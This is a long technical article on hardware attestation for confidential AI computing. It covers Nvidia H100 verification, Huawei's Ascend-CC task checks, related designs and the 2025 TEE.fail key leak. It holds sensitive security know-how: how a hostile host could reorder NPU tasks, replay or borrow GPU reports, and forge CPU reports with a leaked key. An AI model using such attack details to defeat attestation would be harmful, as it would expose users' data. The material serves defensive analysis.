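The verifier now needs the expected hashes. Nvidia publishes them in reference integrity manifests (RIMs), signed files that each cover one software version. Nvidia releases the VBIOS and the driver separately, so the verifier needs a manifest for each. It reads the versions from the metadata block and downloads the manifests for VBIOS 96.00.74.00.1a and driver 535.104.05 from Nvidia's RIM service.

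A host that could substitute its own manifest could make altered firmware look correct, so the verifier checks the manifests much as it checked the GPU. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier completes with a stored root certificate. The verifier queries the chain's revocation status, then verifies the signature on the file and confirms that the file's version is the one it requested.

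The GPU's version numbers determine which manifests apply, so the verifier checks old firmware against the old manifest and may accept it, like the verifier in the earlier example whose list still included version 2.0. Nvidia can prevent this by revoking the old manifest's certificate, after which its remote verification service rejects the GPU. The customer can also set a minimum version, since the verifier's result includes both version numbers.

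### Comparing the records

The verifier merges the two manifests into one list and compares each record in the report with the values the list allows. Four of the 64 records might look like this:

| Record | Value in the report | Allowed by the driver's manifest | Allowed by the VBIOS manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a41c | None listed | a41c | Match |
| 9 | 5e07 | 5e07 | None listed | Match |
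| 17 | 88d2 | 13f0 or 88d2 | None listed | Match |
| 30 | c9b6 | None listed | None listed | Not compared |

Record 30 represents the logged events and policies, which Nvidia cannot predict. The verifier first checks that no record has a value in both manifests, since two values would leave it unclear which one applied.

All the comparisons succeed, and the verifier reports that the measurements match, along with the hardware model and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. *GPU Claims* defines an overall result but does not specify which individual checks determine it. A cautious customer will therefore also read the debugging field and the version numbers.

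### A mismatch at record 9

In December 2026, Google Cloud still warns customers that GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch at record 9. It says it is working on a fix with Nvidia. Customers can clear the error by stopping the VM completely and starting it again, but rebooting from inside the VM does not help.

In the example, record 9 would contain 71bb where the driver's manifest allowed only 5e07. The first version of the remote service's results listed each mismatched record's number, actual value and expected value. Any change to a hash function's input changes the whole hash, so the customer cannot tell from 71bb whether an attacker has replaced the firmware or one harmless setting is different.

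The GPU manifests use generic names such as Measurement_1, so an administrator can't tell from them what record 9 measures. Nvidia does publish what the records measure for one of its network cards, the ConnectX-8. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, record 2 on that card is a hash of a particular piece of firmware and record 3 is a hash of the firmware's configuration. An administrator who saw a mismatch at record 3 would know to check the configuration first.

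Google Cloud does not give the cause of its fault. One possibility is that the GPU records the same event twice. The GPU can extend a record, as a TPM extends its registers. Suppose that the rule were simply

new value = 3 × old value + measurement, modulo 33

and that record 9 starts at 0. When the GPU starts, it adds the measurement 4, so the record contains 4, and Nvidia publishes 4 in the manifest. If the VM then reboots while the GPU keeps its state, the GPU might add the same measurement again. The record would then contain 3 × 4 + 4 = 16. The check fails, although nobody has altered anything. A full reset would set the record back to 0, and the next start would give 4 again. This would fit the workaround, but so would a fault in particular machines, if stopping and restarting the VM moves it to another GPU.

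Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, altered hardware or software, and harmful activity as possible causes of a mismatch. It advises users to reset the GPU, reload the driver and check again. If the error remains, it advises them to stop using the device and inform the machine's owner. For a customer who suspects the owner, only the advice to stop using the device is much use.

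Trying again does not weaken the check, because altered firmware would still produce the wrong hash after a restart. Making an exception for record 9 would be riskier, because an attacker whose changes affected only that record would then pass. Nertney describes a policy step in Nvidia's remote service that can make such exceptions, accepting a GPU despite known mismatches.

### Nvidia's remote service and the verifier inside the VM

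A customer can have the report checked by Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs on Nvidia's servers, or by Nvidia's local verifier, a program that runs inside the customer's VM.

For the remote service, software in the VM collects the report and sends it to Nvidia over an encrypted connection, together with the certificates and the nonce. The service performs the checks described above. Nertney (who wrote in 2023, before later revisions of the service) lists the errors that it returns:

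| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain | "Evidence is not valid" |
| The report's signature is wrong | "Invalid Signature" |
| No manifest exists for the driver version | "Unsupported Driver Version" |
| Nvidia has revoked the manifest's certificate | "RIM Bundle is revoked" |

If everything passes, the service returns a signed token with the results, an identification number and an expiry time. The relying party, such as the hospital, checks the signature with the service's public key and applies its own policy to the token's contents. This resembles the passport model of RFC 9334.

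The service also tries to detect replayed reports. It stores each nonce with a hash of the device's public key for 24 hours and rejects any repeat of that combination. However, each server keeps this record only in its own memory, so a replayed report might be accepted if it reaches a different server. The hospital can still detect the replay by comparing the nonce in the token with the one it sent.

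According to Nvidia's *nras releases*, the service gained support for the Blackwell generation in January 2025 and a fourth version of its interface that April. In the earlier format, a single yes-or-no field showed whether the GPU's certificates were genuine, current and unrevoked and whether the firmware identifier matched. The newer format reports these results separately, so a customer can see which check failed. *GPU Claims* still describes the check of the chip's generation as accepting only Ampere and Hopper.

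The local verifier makes the same kind of checks but produces its result inside the VM. In NVAT, a customer selects it with an option on the command that runs the check. It still needs a network connection, because it downloads manifests and queries revocation status from Nvidia. Nertney says that Nvidia will provide options for sites without a network connection, but warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

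The local verifier checks the same signed report, with the same certificates, that the remote service would check. This differs from local attestation, which relies on a secret key shared within one machine. In Google Cloud's tool, one command collects the evidence in a file and another checks the file against the nonce. The second command reads only the file, so in principle the hospital could run it on its own computer.

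The two methods differ in what they ask the user to trust:

| | Remote service | Local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who reaches the verdict | A server that Nvidia runs | A program in the customer's VM |
| What someone outside the VM receives | A token that Nvidia's service has signed | Whatever the VM sends |
| What the user has to trust besides the GPU and its manifests | Nvidia's servers, signing keys and exceptions policy | Everything privileged in the VM, including the operating system and driver |

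Users of either method already rely on Nvidia for the chip, its firmware and the reference values. The remote service adds a smaller risk that someone breaks into it or that Nvidia runs it carelessly. Someone who built the VM and knows that it started correctly can trust the local verifier as they trust the rest of the VM. A remote user first has to confirm, from the CPU's attestation, that the VM contains the genuine verifier.

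The local verifier also cannot protect itself from the driver, which runs in the operating system's kernel and so has full access to ordinary programs. A malicious driver could leave the certificates alone and change the verifier's answer. Replacing the root certificate is therefore most useful when the check runs on another machine, out of the driver's reach.

### Who allows the GPU to start work

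Published accounts disagree about what happens after a successful check. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation chain has been validated. If this were true, a working session would be evidence that someone had checked the GPU.

Nvidia's documents and driver code show a different order. Nertney explains that loading the driver starts the key exchange. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GSP each derive the session keys from the resulting secret, so the GPU has no finished set of keys to withhold. The verifier runs later and obtains the report through the driver, which already has the keys.

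The step that follows the check is a separate one. In confidential mode, the GPU has a ready state, and the *Confidential Computing definitions* describe its two values as accepting or not accepting client requests. Until someone sets it to ready, programs cannot use the GPU. Nvidia's documentation for NVAT states that a successful attestation does not set it automatically, and that the user or the control plane (the software that manages the machines) must do so. An administrator does this with the command

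nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1

Google Cloud tells customers to run it after every reboot. If they switch the GPU out of the ready state, they have to reboot the VM before they can switch the GPU back.

So software in the VM, or whoever controls that software, decides whether to use the GPU, and the GPU does not evaluate its own report. Only this arrangement would work against a fake device, because an emulator would not withhold keys after failing a check.

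The confusion has two likely sources. The hypervisor turns on confidential mode before the VM starts, and the GPU is already in that mode when it signs the report, but Nvidia's overview of its services calls attestation the "gatekeeper" that verifies the hardware before allowing confidential computing modes. The default policy of Nvidia's older local verifier also let programs use the GPU only after a successful check, which could look like a restriction in the hardware. Asad and Grunseid may also have had in mind systems where a server outside the machine withholds a key, such as the one that decrypts a model, until it receives a valid report.

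The ready state therefore does not prove to a remote user that the report was checked, because anyone with administrator rights in the VM can run the command without checking it. If the customer leaves this step to the cloud provider's control plane, the customer's protection depends on the provider's decision. To be sure that the check happened, a remote user needs either a token with their own nonce or evidence that the VM's start-up software always performs the check before running the command. Nvidia's definitions also do not specify whether the GPU or the driver rejects requests before the GPU is ready. If the driver does, a modified driver could let them through.

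### What the report leaves out

In 2026 a developer asked on Nvidia's forum whether attestation could identify the process, container or model running on a confidential GPU at a given time. The list of results in *GPU Claims* implies that it cannot. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU, none of which describes a job. They cover the nonce, the certificates, the manifests, the measurements, the versions, the hardware's identity, and the secure boot and debugging settings.

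The report does not include a hash of the customer's program, partly because a customer normally requests the report before making the GPU ready, when no program has yet run on it. A report requested during a job would have the same 64 records of firmware, settings and events, still with no program hash. By contrast, Graphcore's report for its IPU included the hash of a manifest describing the whole job, and Graviton had a separate command for measuring a user's code.

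The GPU's report does not cover the model or program the GPU is running. Two customers on identical H100s, one running a medical model and the other mining cryptocurrency, could get the same measurements. To check that a cloud provider is running the model it promised, a customer needs evidence from the CPU, whose report can cover the software in the VM that sends the GPU its work.

The GPU does not measure the user data it processes. Encryption keeps this data secret and detects changes to it between the driver and the GPU, but a program in the VM could give the GPU the wrong file without changing the attestation report.

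Nvidia's report contains the requester's nonce but nothing that identifies the VM. The nonce shows that some genuine GPU answered this request, but not that the GPU is attached to this VM, so an attacker could pass on a report from another machine. Graviton's quote, by contrast, included a hash of the user's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key could use it.

**The driver.** Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly, as a reply in a forum thread on the subject explained. The driver's manifest describes the firmware that the driver delivers to the GPU. The developer who opened the thread had assumed, as the phrase "driver measurements" suggests, that the report covers the driver in the VM. That developer compiled and loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and the measurements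 still matched the manifest.

This omission is serious because the driver holds the session keys and encrypts the traffic. A modified driver could leak the user's data while the GPU's report still passed verification. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot for their VM so that it loads only signed GPU drivers, and describes the official driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU. A remote user still needs evidence from the CPU that Secure Boot is on and that the VM started the right software.

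The records cover settings and events only up to the moment of signing, and the firmware only as the GPU loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that firmware, even a new report may not reveal the attack.

The session keys give some protection after the check. If the host swaps the GPU during a job, the new GPU does not have the keys, and the driver cannot decrypt its replies. The H100 also refuses to set up a new session until a reset has erased its memory. Nvidia's driver normally shuts down its connection to a GPU when no program is using the GPU, which would destroy the keys. Customers therefore have to run nvidia-persistenced, a background program that keeps the driver loaded. Google Cloud warns that restarting this program can break the secure connection and force a reboot of the VM, after which the customer has to set the GPU to ready again.

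## 2024: Checking every task on an NPU

Gu and colleagues say Nvidia's device attestation is meant to prove that a confidential virtual machine is communicating with a genuine, uncompromised GPU. But such a GPU still runs whatever work the driver sends it, so a hostile host that controls the driver can make a genuine chip with the latest firmware run the wrong job.

Ascend-CC, a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A NPU, has the chip check each task before running it. Researchers at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich published it in July 2024 and presented a revised version under the name GuardAIn in 2025. *GuardAIn* (Dhar, Thorens et al., 2025) argues against relying on a CPU TEE. A CPU TEE adds the CPU and often a whole guest operating system to what the user has to trust, it restricts the accelerator to particular CPUs, and researchers have repeatedly broken CPU TEEs through side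 channels. In Ascend-CC, the user has to trust only the NPU and its firmware.

### How a hostile driver can misuse the queue

AI software such as PyTorch breaks a model into tasks. Each task runs one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, or copies data between the host and the NPU. The runtime on the host writes the tasks into a reserved area of the NPU's memory. A task is a short record that contains the addresses of the operator's program (its binary), its arguments, and a workspace for intermediate values.

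The runtime can send tasks one at a time as they become ready (eager mode) or send the whole list at once (graph mode). In graph mode, it then sends an executeModel command. The NPU's task scheduler reads the list in order and gives each task to one of 32 AI Cores, which do the neural-network arithmetic, or to one of four general-purpose Arm cores, called AI CPUs.

A driver that writes this list can also add tasks, leave some out, change their order, or redirect a task by giving it the start address of a different program. Encrypting the model and the data does not prevent this, because the chip has to decrypt both to compute with them, and the tasks determine what happens to them afterwards.

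Ascend-CC assumes that the model and the data belong to different parties, who trust neither each other nor the cloud provider. The result goes to the data owner, so the chip encrypts it under the data owner's key. If the host inserts a task that copies some of the model's weights into the result, the data owner can decrypt them. Even keeping the weights secret therefore depends on the chip running the right tasks.

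### Keys and locked memory

The 910A has a key in its fuses and a security module that derives new keys from it for every session. The model owner and the data owner each run a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the NPU over the untrusted host, which gives them separate keys shared with the NPU, K_M for the model owner and K_D for the data owner. During the exchange, the NPU sends its signed firmware version so both owners can refuse outdated firmware.

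Dhar and colleagues call the start-up process measured boot, but it also includes secure boot, because the NPU verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. They assume that the cloud provider has the public-key infrastructure for authenticating the NPU. Since the users distrust this provider, the certificates would have to chain to the manufacturer; otherwise the provider could certify the key of an emulated NPU.

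The host normally reads and writes the NPU's memory directly, through an address-translation unit on the NPU. When the host sends executeModel, the firmware removes the host's entries from this unit. The scheduler allows decryption to start only after the memory manager confirms that the host has lost access. If the removal fails, the NPU stops.

The memory manager also rejects any request to place an output in memory that is already in use. Otherwise, the host could name the model's location as the output area and collect the decrypted weights when the NPU reopened that area. At the end of a run, the NPU encrypts the result, overwrites the input with zeros and gives the host access to those two areas. The model stays locked until the host unloads it or resets the NPU.

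The programs that encrypt and decrypt run on the AI CPUs and are part of the firmware, so nobody can substitute their own versions. The firmware also blocks debugging commands, which could otherwise read the memory.

### The check on a matrix multiplication

The running example in *GuardAIn* has three tasks. The first copies two matrices to the NPU, the second multiplies them, and the third copies the product back. The host loads the tasks' programs (B1, B2 and B3) at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30.

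The protocol uses message authentication codes (MACs). The numbers below are invented and replace the real MAC with a rule that anyone can check by hand:

code = key + first item + 2 × second item + 4 × third item, modulo 33

The code for a single item is the key plus that item. The model owner's key K_M is 7, and the data owner's key K_D is 10.

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and the three programs under K_M and computes a MAC for each program. Suppose that these are 4 for B1, 9 for B2 and 5 for B3. The model owner then computes one more code over the three MACs in order, which gives 7 + 4 + 18 + 20 = 49, or 16. This is the sequence code. The host receives the encrypted model and the sequence code, and the data owner receives the sequence code.
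2. The host copies the encrypted model to the NPU and writes the three tasks with the start addresses 16, 32 and 48. It sends this list of addresses to the data owner.
3. The data owner computes two codes under K_D. P1 covers the addresses and is 10 + 16 + 64 + 192 = 282, or 18. P2 covers the sequence code and is 10 + 16 = 26. The data owner sends both to the host.
4. The host sends executeModel together with P1. The NPU cuts off the host's access to its memory, including the task queue.
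5. The scheduler reads the start addresses from the locked queue and computes their code under K_D. It gets 18, which equals P1. With any other value it would stop.
6. The scheduler starts the decryption program on an AI CPU. The host supplies this program with P1, P2 and the list of addresses. The program checks P1 again, decrypts the three programs at those addresses and verifies the MAC of each.
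7. The decryption program recomputes the sequence code under K_M and gets 16. It then computes the code of 16 under K_D and gets 26, which equals P2. Only now does it decrypt the weights, and the model runs.

The data owner cannot tell whether the addresses in step 2 are right and authenticates whatever list the host sends. The protocol still catches a false list because the last check depends on the programs that the NPU finds at those addresses:

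| What the host does | Check that fails | Value computed | Value expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the first two tasks | P1 | 2 | 18 |
| Removes the third task | P1 | 24 | 18 |
| Points the second task at B1 | P1 | 19 | 18 |
| Leaves the tasks alone but swaps B2 and B3 in memory | P2 | 1 | 26 |
| Swaps the last two tasks and sends the data owner the swapped list | P2 | 1 | 26 |

A data owner who works with the host to steal the weights also fails. They can produce a P1 for any list, but a P2 for a different order of programs requires a different sequence code, and only the model owner and the NPU have the key for that code. They can't reuse codes from an earlier session because the NPU's keys change every session.

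This invented rule would be useless in practice because, unlike with a real MAC, anyone who saw a code and the items it covers could subtract to find the key.

### The arguments are not covered

A task contains other addresses besides its start address. In the example, the multiplication task has an argument address, 0xf1, and a workspace address, 0xa0. The first matrix is at 0xf1, the second at 0xf3 and the space for the product at 0xf5. The copy tasks each have a source and a destination address.

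Neither P1 nor P2 includes these values. If the host changed the multiplication's argument address from 0xf1 to 0xf3 before sending executeModel, the scheduler would still compute 18 and the decryption program would still compute 26, so the NPU would run the correct program on the wrong data. Locking the memory would not prevent this, because it only stops the host from changing a task after the lock.

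A more serious result than a wrong product is that the model's own copying program, given a different source address, might copy weights instead of the intended data. Dhar and colleagues list copying weights into the result as an attack a hostile host could attempt, and say that task attestation prevents it. The rule against overlapping outputs doesn't obviously help, since it limits where the host may place an output, not what a task may read. The paper's description of the prototype also mentions only a code over the start addresses. The firmware may check the arguments in a way the paper doesn't describe, but the published account leaves a gap in this part of the security claim.

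Extending the codes to the whole task record could fix this, but it would be hard. The arguments are addresses that the host chooses when it loads the model, so the model owner cannot know them in advance. The NPU would need rules for which addresses each task may use, for example that the second task must read what the first one wrote.

### The round trip to the data owner

Steps 2 and 3 require the data owner to be online when the host loads the model, because the addresses are not known until then. Dhar and colleagues imagine the data owner's side as a browser that holds K_D and encrypts the user's questions. Such a browser could do the data owner's part of these steps automatically. In their prototype, the runtime fetched the codes over an ordinary network connection. They do not report how long this took or how far apart the two ends were.

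The delay should matter little if it occurs once per load. A 50-millisecond round trip to the data owner would add 50 milliseconds to the 26 seconds it takes to load Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In eager mode, however, a model with 1,000 tasks would spend 50 seconds waiting for the data owner if the NPU had to check each task separately. The protocol begins with executeModel, the command for graph mode.

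The round trip may not be necessary. The scheduler already reads the true list of addresses from the queue, but the decryption program gets its list from the host, and P1 connects the two. Passing the scheduler's list straight to the decryption program would seem to provide the same connection without involving the data owner. The data owner would still have to authorise the sequence code, but could do so before the model was loaded.

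The paper is unclear about how often the check takes place. Its diagram of the model's life in memory shows attestation once, when the NPU locks and decrypts the model, followed by many rounds of input and output. In its description of the prototype, however, the scheduler recomputes the code over the start addresses whenever it receives executeModel. Checking on every executeModel would protect more, because it would also detect a queue that the host had rewritten between rounds.

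### What each owner can prove afterwards

Neither owner receives a signed statement about the tasks. The data owner sends two codes, and the NPU runs the model only if the checks succeed. If the data owner gets a result that decrypts under K_D, they can infer that the NPU which took part in the key exchange produced it and that the tasks matched. The inference depends on the firmware version that the NPU signed during the exchange, and on knowing that this version performs the check.

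The model owner learns even less, because it receives no message at the end of a run. It has to rely on the firmware to keep the weights encrypted whenever the queue is wrong.

The data owner cannot prove the result to anyone else, because anyone who has K_D could have computed the result's MAC. To show a regulator that a certain model produced a diagnosis, a hospital would need a signature from a key that only the NPU has. The NPU signs its firmware version, but the protocol has no signature that covers the tasks or the result.

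The data owner cannot work out which model ran, either. The sequence code is a MAC under K_M, a key the data owner does not have, so the data owner has to take the model owner's word for what the code represents. The code shows that the NPU ran the programs the model owner intended, in the intended order. A dishonest model owner could therefore supply a different model from the one it advertised, and every check in Ascend-CC would pass. On Graphcore's IPU, each party to a job could compile the agreed source script and compare the result with the hash in the signed report.

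Dhar and colleagues treat a dishonest model owner mainly as someone trying to steal data. An operator could copy a user's input into the output for later collection, but only the data owner can decrypt the output. They exclude bugs in the model's own programs that copy weights to the data owner. Their security analysis, which they call informal, argues for each dishonest party that a mechanism blocks each attack. It includes no mathematical proof or check by a protocol-analysis tool such as the one the SAGE team used. A formal analysis would have had to state exactly which fields of a task the codes cover.

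### Measured overhead

The team added about 2,000 lines of code to the driver, firmware, runtime and PyTorch adapter of a real 910A. This prototype provides stronger evidence than those of Graviton and HIX, which used emulated hardware, although its model owner was a server that had already agreed on a key with the NPU. The tests compared single-inference times on the modified and original software, with one request at a time.

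The paper's summary gives an overhead of 0.91% for GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, and 0.028% for Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, which has 8 billion. Both figures are for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. For the small model this was the longest input tested and therefore the most favourable:

| Length of input to GPT-Neo-125M, in tokens | Added time per inference |
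|---|---|
| 50 | 16.03% |
| 100 | 13.74% |
| 500 | 5.34% |
| 1,000 | 2.60% |
| 1,500 | 1.55% |
| 2,000 | 0.91% |

Encryption time grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation time grows roughly with the square of that length, so the relative overhead falls as inputs get longer. For the larger Llama models, the overhead stayed below 0.1% at every input length. Protection did not change the models' answers. In training, the overhead was 0.16% for nanoGPT, a small language model, and about 0.0003% for ResNet-152, an image classifier. For training, the model owner compiles the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update into one list ahead of time, so a single check covers all three.

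These percentages leave out the work of locking, checking and decrypting a model when the host loads it. For GPT-Neo, this work added about 0.17 seconds to the load time, an increase of 50 to 71%. Larger models take longer. With standard 4-kilobyte memory pages, removing and restoring the host's access took about 7 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. With 1-gigabyte pages, it would take about 0.2 milliseconds, since the model needs about 14 pages and each takes about 15 microseconds.

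Decryption is harder to speed up. The four AI CPUs decrypt up to 6.1 gigabytes per second in small chunks and about 1.6 in large ones, so decrypting the 14 gigabytes of Llama-2-7B would take between 2 and 9 seconds. That delay would be negligible for a service that keeps a model loaded for days, but noticeable for one that swaps models for every customer.

### One customer on one chip

Ascend-CC allows only one model and one data owner on an NPU at a time. If two people used the same model, a dishonest model owner could write an operator that copies one person's question into the other's answer, and the data owners' separate keys would not prevent it. Dhar and colleagues suggest marking each memory page with its owner and tracking where data moves, but the host manages the NPU's page tables, so the chip would have to take over that job. They defend the limit by arguing that large language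 models fill an accelerator's memory anyway. It still makes a public chatbot expensive, because such services save money by answering many people's questions together.

The design is also limited to a single NPU, and a 910A's 32 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a 13-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision together with a long input. Splitting a model over several chips would require each chip to encrypt what it sends to the others. The links between 910A chips carry 60 gigabytes per second, about ten times the AI CPUs' peak encryption speed. The paper leaves link-encryption hardware to future work.

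The host can also see the model's structure, because the runtime needs the list of layers to create the tasks. The model owner can replace the layers' names with random ones but cannot hide how many layers there are or how they connect.

### "Single task attestation" and "task attestation"

Dhar and colleagues compare their design with 13 others in a table whose attestation column leaves out whatever the CPU or host provides. These are some of its entries:

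| Design | What it trusts on the host | Attestation that the table credits |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton | Intel SGX, but not the driver | Hardware root of trust, remote attestation, single task attestation |
| HIX | Intel SGX and the driver | Local attestation |
| Graphcore's IPU | Nothing | Hardware root of trust, secure boot, remote attestation |
| Nvidia's H100 | A confidential virtual machine and the driver | Hardware root of trust, secure boot, remote attestation |
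| ShEF | Nothing | Hardware root of trust, secure boot, remote attestation |
| Ascend-CC | Nothing | Hardware root of trust, secure boot, remote attestation, task attestation |

Only Graviton has the entry for single-task attestation, and only Ascend-CC has the entry for task attestation in general. The paper spells out the abbreviations but doesn't define the difference, so readers have to infer it from what each system measures.

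In Graviton, the signed quote covers the platform and one protected context, and a separate command measures the memory pages that the runtime selects. This attestation can fairly be called "single task", but Graviton also protects later tasks. The runtime encrypts every launch command, which contains the address of the kernel's code, its entry point, the arrangement of its threads and the values of its arguments. Graviton therefore protects the arguments, which Ascend-CC's codes do not cover.

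Graviton and Ascend-CC differ in who writes the queue. In Graviton, a runtime that the user trusts writes it, either in a CPU enclave or on the user's own premises, so the GPU only has to make sure that the commands arrive as sent. Ascend-CC accepts a queue from an untrusted driver and compares it with values that the owners authorised. Single-task attestation, in this sense, covers one isolated context and the code loaded into it, whereas per-task attestation covers the whole queue.

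The table undervalues some earlier work. It lists Graphcore's IPU as lacking task attestation, although the IPU's signed report contains the hash of a manifest for the whole job. It also omits GuardNN, which the paper mentions as related work.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) gives the accelerator a small set of extra instructions, none of which can output secrets unencrypted. A hostile host sees only encrypted data, whatever sequence of instructions it sends. The host can still change the instruction schedule, as the Graphcore team objected, but GuardNN's optional integrity mode reveals the change afterwards. The accelerator hashes the input and weights as they arrive and keeps a running hash of the instructions it executes and their operands. The SignOutput instruction then signs these hashes and the hash of the output with the accelerator's private key.

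GuardNN can check the instruction sequence after the run because one remote user owns both the model and the input. A wrong sequence gives that user a wrong answer but reveals nothing to anyone else. In Ascend-CC, the model and the data have different owners, so a check after the run would come too late to keep the weights from the data owner. GuardNN's user also gets the signed statement that Ascend-CC lacks, and could show it to the regulator in the earlier example. The user has to know which instruction sequence to expect, since the host's software chooses the schedule.

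| | Graviton | GuardNN with integrity mode | Ascend-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the queue | A trusted runtime | The untrusted host | The untrusted host |
| What the check covers | Every command, with its parameters | Every executed instruction, with its operands | Every program and the order of programs |
| When the check happens | As each command arrives | After the run | Before the run |
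| Who checks | The GPU | The user | The NPU |
| Evidence of the work | MACs under a shared key | A signature on the result and the instructions | None beyond a result that decrypts |

Hua and colleagues designed and simulated GuardNN's protection for instructions but did not build it in hardware. They did build the encryption part on an FPGA, where it slowed image-recognition networks by at most 3.1%. The prototype was mainly a functional demonstration, because AMD's Xilinx FPGAs did not offer secure remote attestation of the loaded circuit.

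### Later work

Dhar and colleagues expect their method to work on most accelerators that receive work as a list of tasks, including GPUs and Google's TPUs, but they tested it only on the 910A. A later design addresses the same weakness differently.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) protects language models that run on a user's device, where trusted software in the secure world of Arm's TrustZone can control the NPU. It splits the NPU driver into a full driver, which stays in the untrusted operating system and manages power, set-up and scheduling, and a small driver in the secure world, which launches the protected jobs. For each protected job, the small driver gives the full driver an empty placeholder to queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the full driver hands over control of the NPU. The small driver then switches the NPU into a secure mode and runs the real job, after which the full driver discards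 the placeholder and continues.

The untrusted driver thus decides when a protected job runs, but the job's contents never enter its queue. In *TZ-LLM*, the small driver also verifies the results of the management work left to the full driver. This design again relies on trusted software on the CPU, which Ascend-CC was built to avoid.

Ascend-CC checks tasks before they run but does not track the path a program takes during execution. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards control-flow attestation, which checks that path, for programs that run on a CPU and a GPU together.

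## 2025: Leaked keys and the question of where the machine is

Every check described so far ends with a signature, which identifies a chip only while nobody else has the chip's key. In the earlier example with small numbers, the emulator could not answer the nonce 8 because it needed the fused private key 7 to sign the condensed value 3. An attacker who has learned the key can compute 3⁷ mod 33 = 9 on any computer. The verifier then computes 9³ mod 33 = 3, as expected. The certificate, nonce and measurement are also correct, so the relying party releases its secrets to an emulator.

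In 2025, attestation keys leaked from CPUs. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists two attacks from earlier that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with older memory. A third, TEE.fail, worked on current servers and also affected GPUs.

### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reported that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment can obtain the key that Intel's attestation depends on. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

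This key is the processor's provisioning certification key. Intel issues a certificate for it, and the key certifies the keys that sign reports for both SGX enclaves and virtual machines protected by TDX. The server had every available security update, and Intel's verification gave it the best possible status, UpToDate. With the key, the team could sign any report on any computer, even one without a TEE. One of its false TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as UpToDate, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

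The result for AMD was narrower. On AMD's newest server processors, the team obtained a signing key that belonged to software inside a CVM, but it did not report obtaining the key that signs AMD's attestation reports.

### A genuine GPU report from another computer

The team also tested dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines, some of them with Nvidia GPUs. A user of such a service expects both a CPU report and a GPU report. The team forged the CPU report with the leaked key and presented a GPU report from a different computer as its own. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without any protection.

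No GPU key leaked. A real GPU had signed the report, and every certificate in its chain was valid. But Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine the GPU is attached to, so an attacker can forward even a fresh nonce to a GPU in another computer.

Normally the CPU's evidence makes up for this, because it shows the user that the software in the CVM is unaltered and can be relied on to attest the GPU it is really using. If the CPU report is false, the GPU report proves only that a good GPU exists somewhere.

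If the GPU had signed a value that identified the virtual machine, the borrowed report would have failed, unless the attacker could also get that GPU to sign for the false machine. Even then, the user would have sent data to the false machine, where the attacker could read it before any GPU was involved. Linking the CPU and GPU reports therefore helps only if the CPU's key is still secret.

Such a leak defeats HIX and SAGE altogether. A GPU's own key is harder, though not necessarily impossible, to extract this way, because recent server GPUs keep their memory inside the chip package, while a server's main memory sits on separate modules.

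### Physical access in the threat models

Intel and AMD treated TEE.fail as a physical attack outside their scope, not as a flaw to fix. Intel said the work did not change its position on such attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

Customers may have expected more protection than the manufacturers promise. According to Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as keeping data from unauthorised parties, who can include the infrastructure's owner and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Researchers who build on the chips usually promise only what the manufacturers do. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting AI models with TDX and Nvidia's H100, does not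 cover attacks that tamper with memory buses or physically swap GPUs.

Cloud operators answer that strangers cannot reach their servers. The Ritual employee's assessment describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An intruder would have to get equipment past these, install it on a running server and leave with the data, and several people would probably notice. According to the assessment, the attack itself takes about 15 minutes, so the protection depends entirely on the building's security.

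Whether this answer suffices depends on the user:

- A hospital that rents a GPU directly from a large cloud provider can reasonably accept it, if it trusts the provider not to tamper with its own servers. The two have a contract, and a proven attack would cost the provider far more business than one customer's data is worth.
- The hospital's patients are in a weaker position. They send data to a service and cannot check which company's building it runs in.
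- The answer fails for a network that lets anyone join with a valid attestation report. The person who runs the server also has physical access to it, and may profit from reading the data.
- It also fails for a user who distrusts the data centre's owner, because the owner employs the guards.

*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, similarly distinguishes customers with a contract from open networks whose members do not trust one another. Guards also do not protect against a government that legally compels the provider to cooperate. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer whom the Ritual employee quotes, thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary was the wrong goal, and that confidential computing is valuable because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

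Even the hospital, which relies on a well-guarded data centre, has to know that the machine answering it is in that building. Its verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, including one in an attacker's garage. If a dishonest employee of the provider redirects the hospital's connection to that processor, the data centre's guards no longer protect the machine the hospital is using.

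### Revocation and its limits

A manufacturer can revoke a leaked key's certificate only if it knows which key leaked. It may not find out, because a thief has no reason to disclose the theft and a report forged with the key looks the same as a real one.

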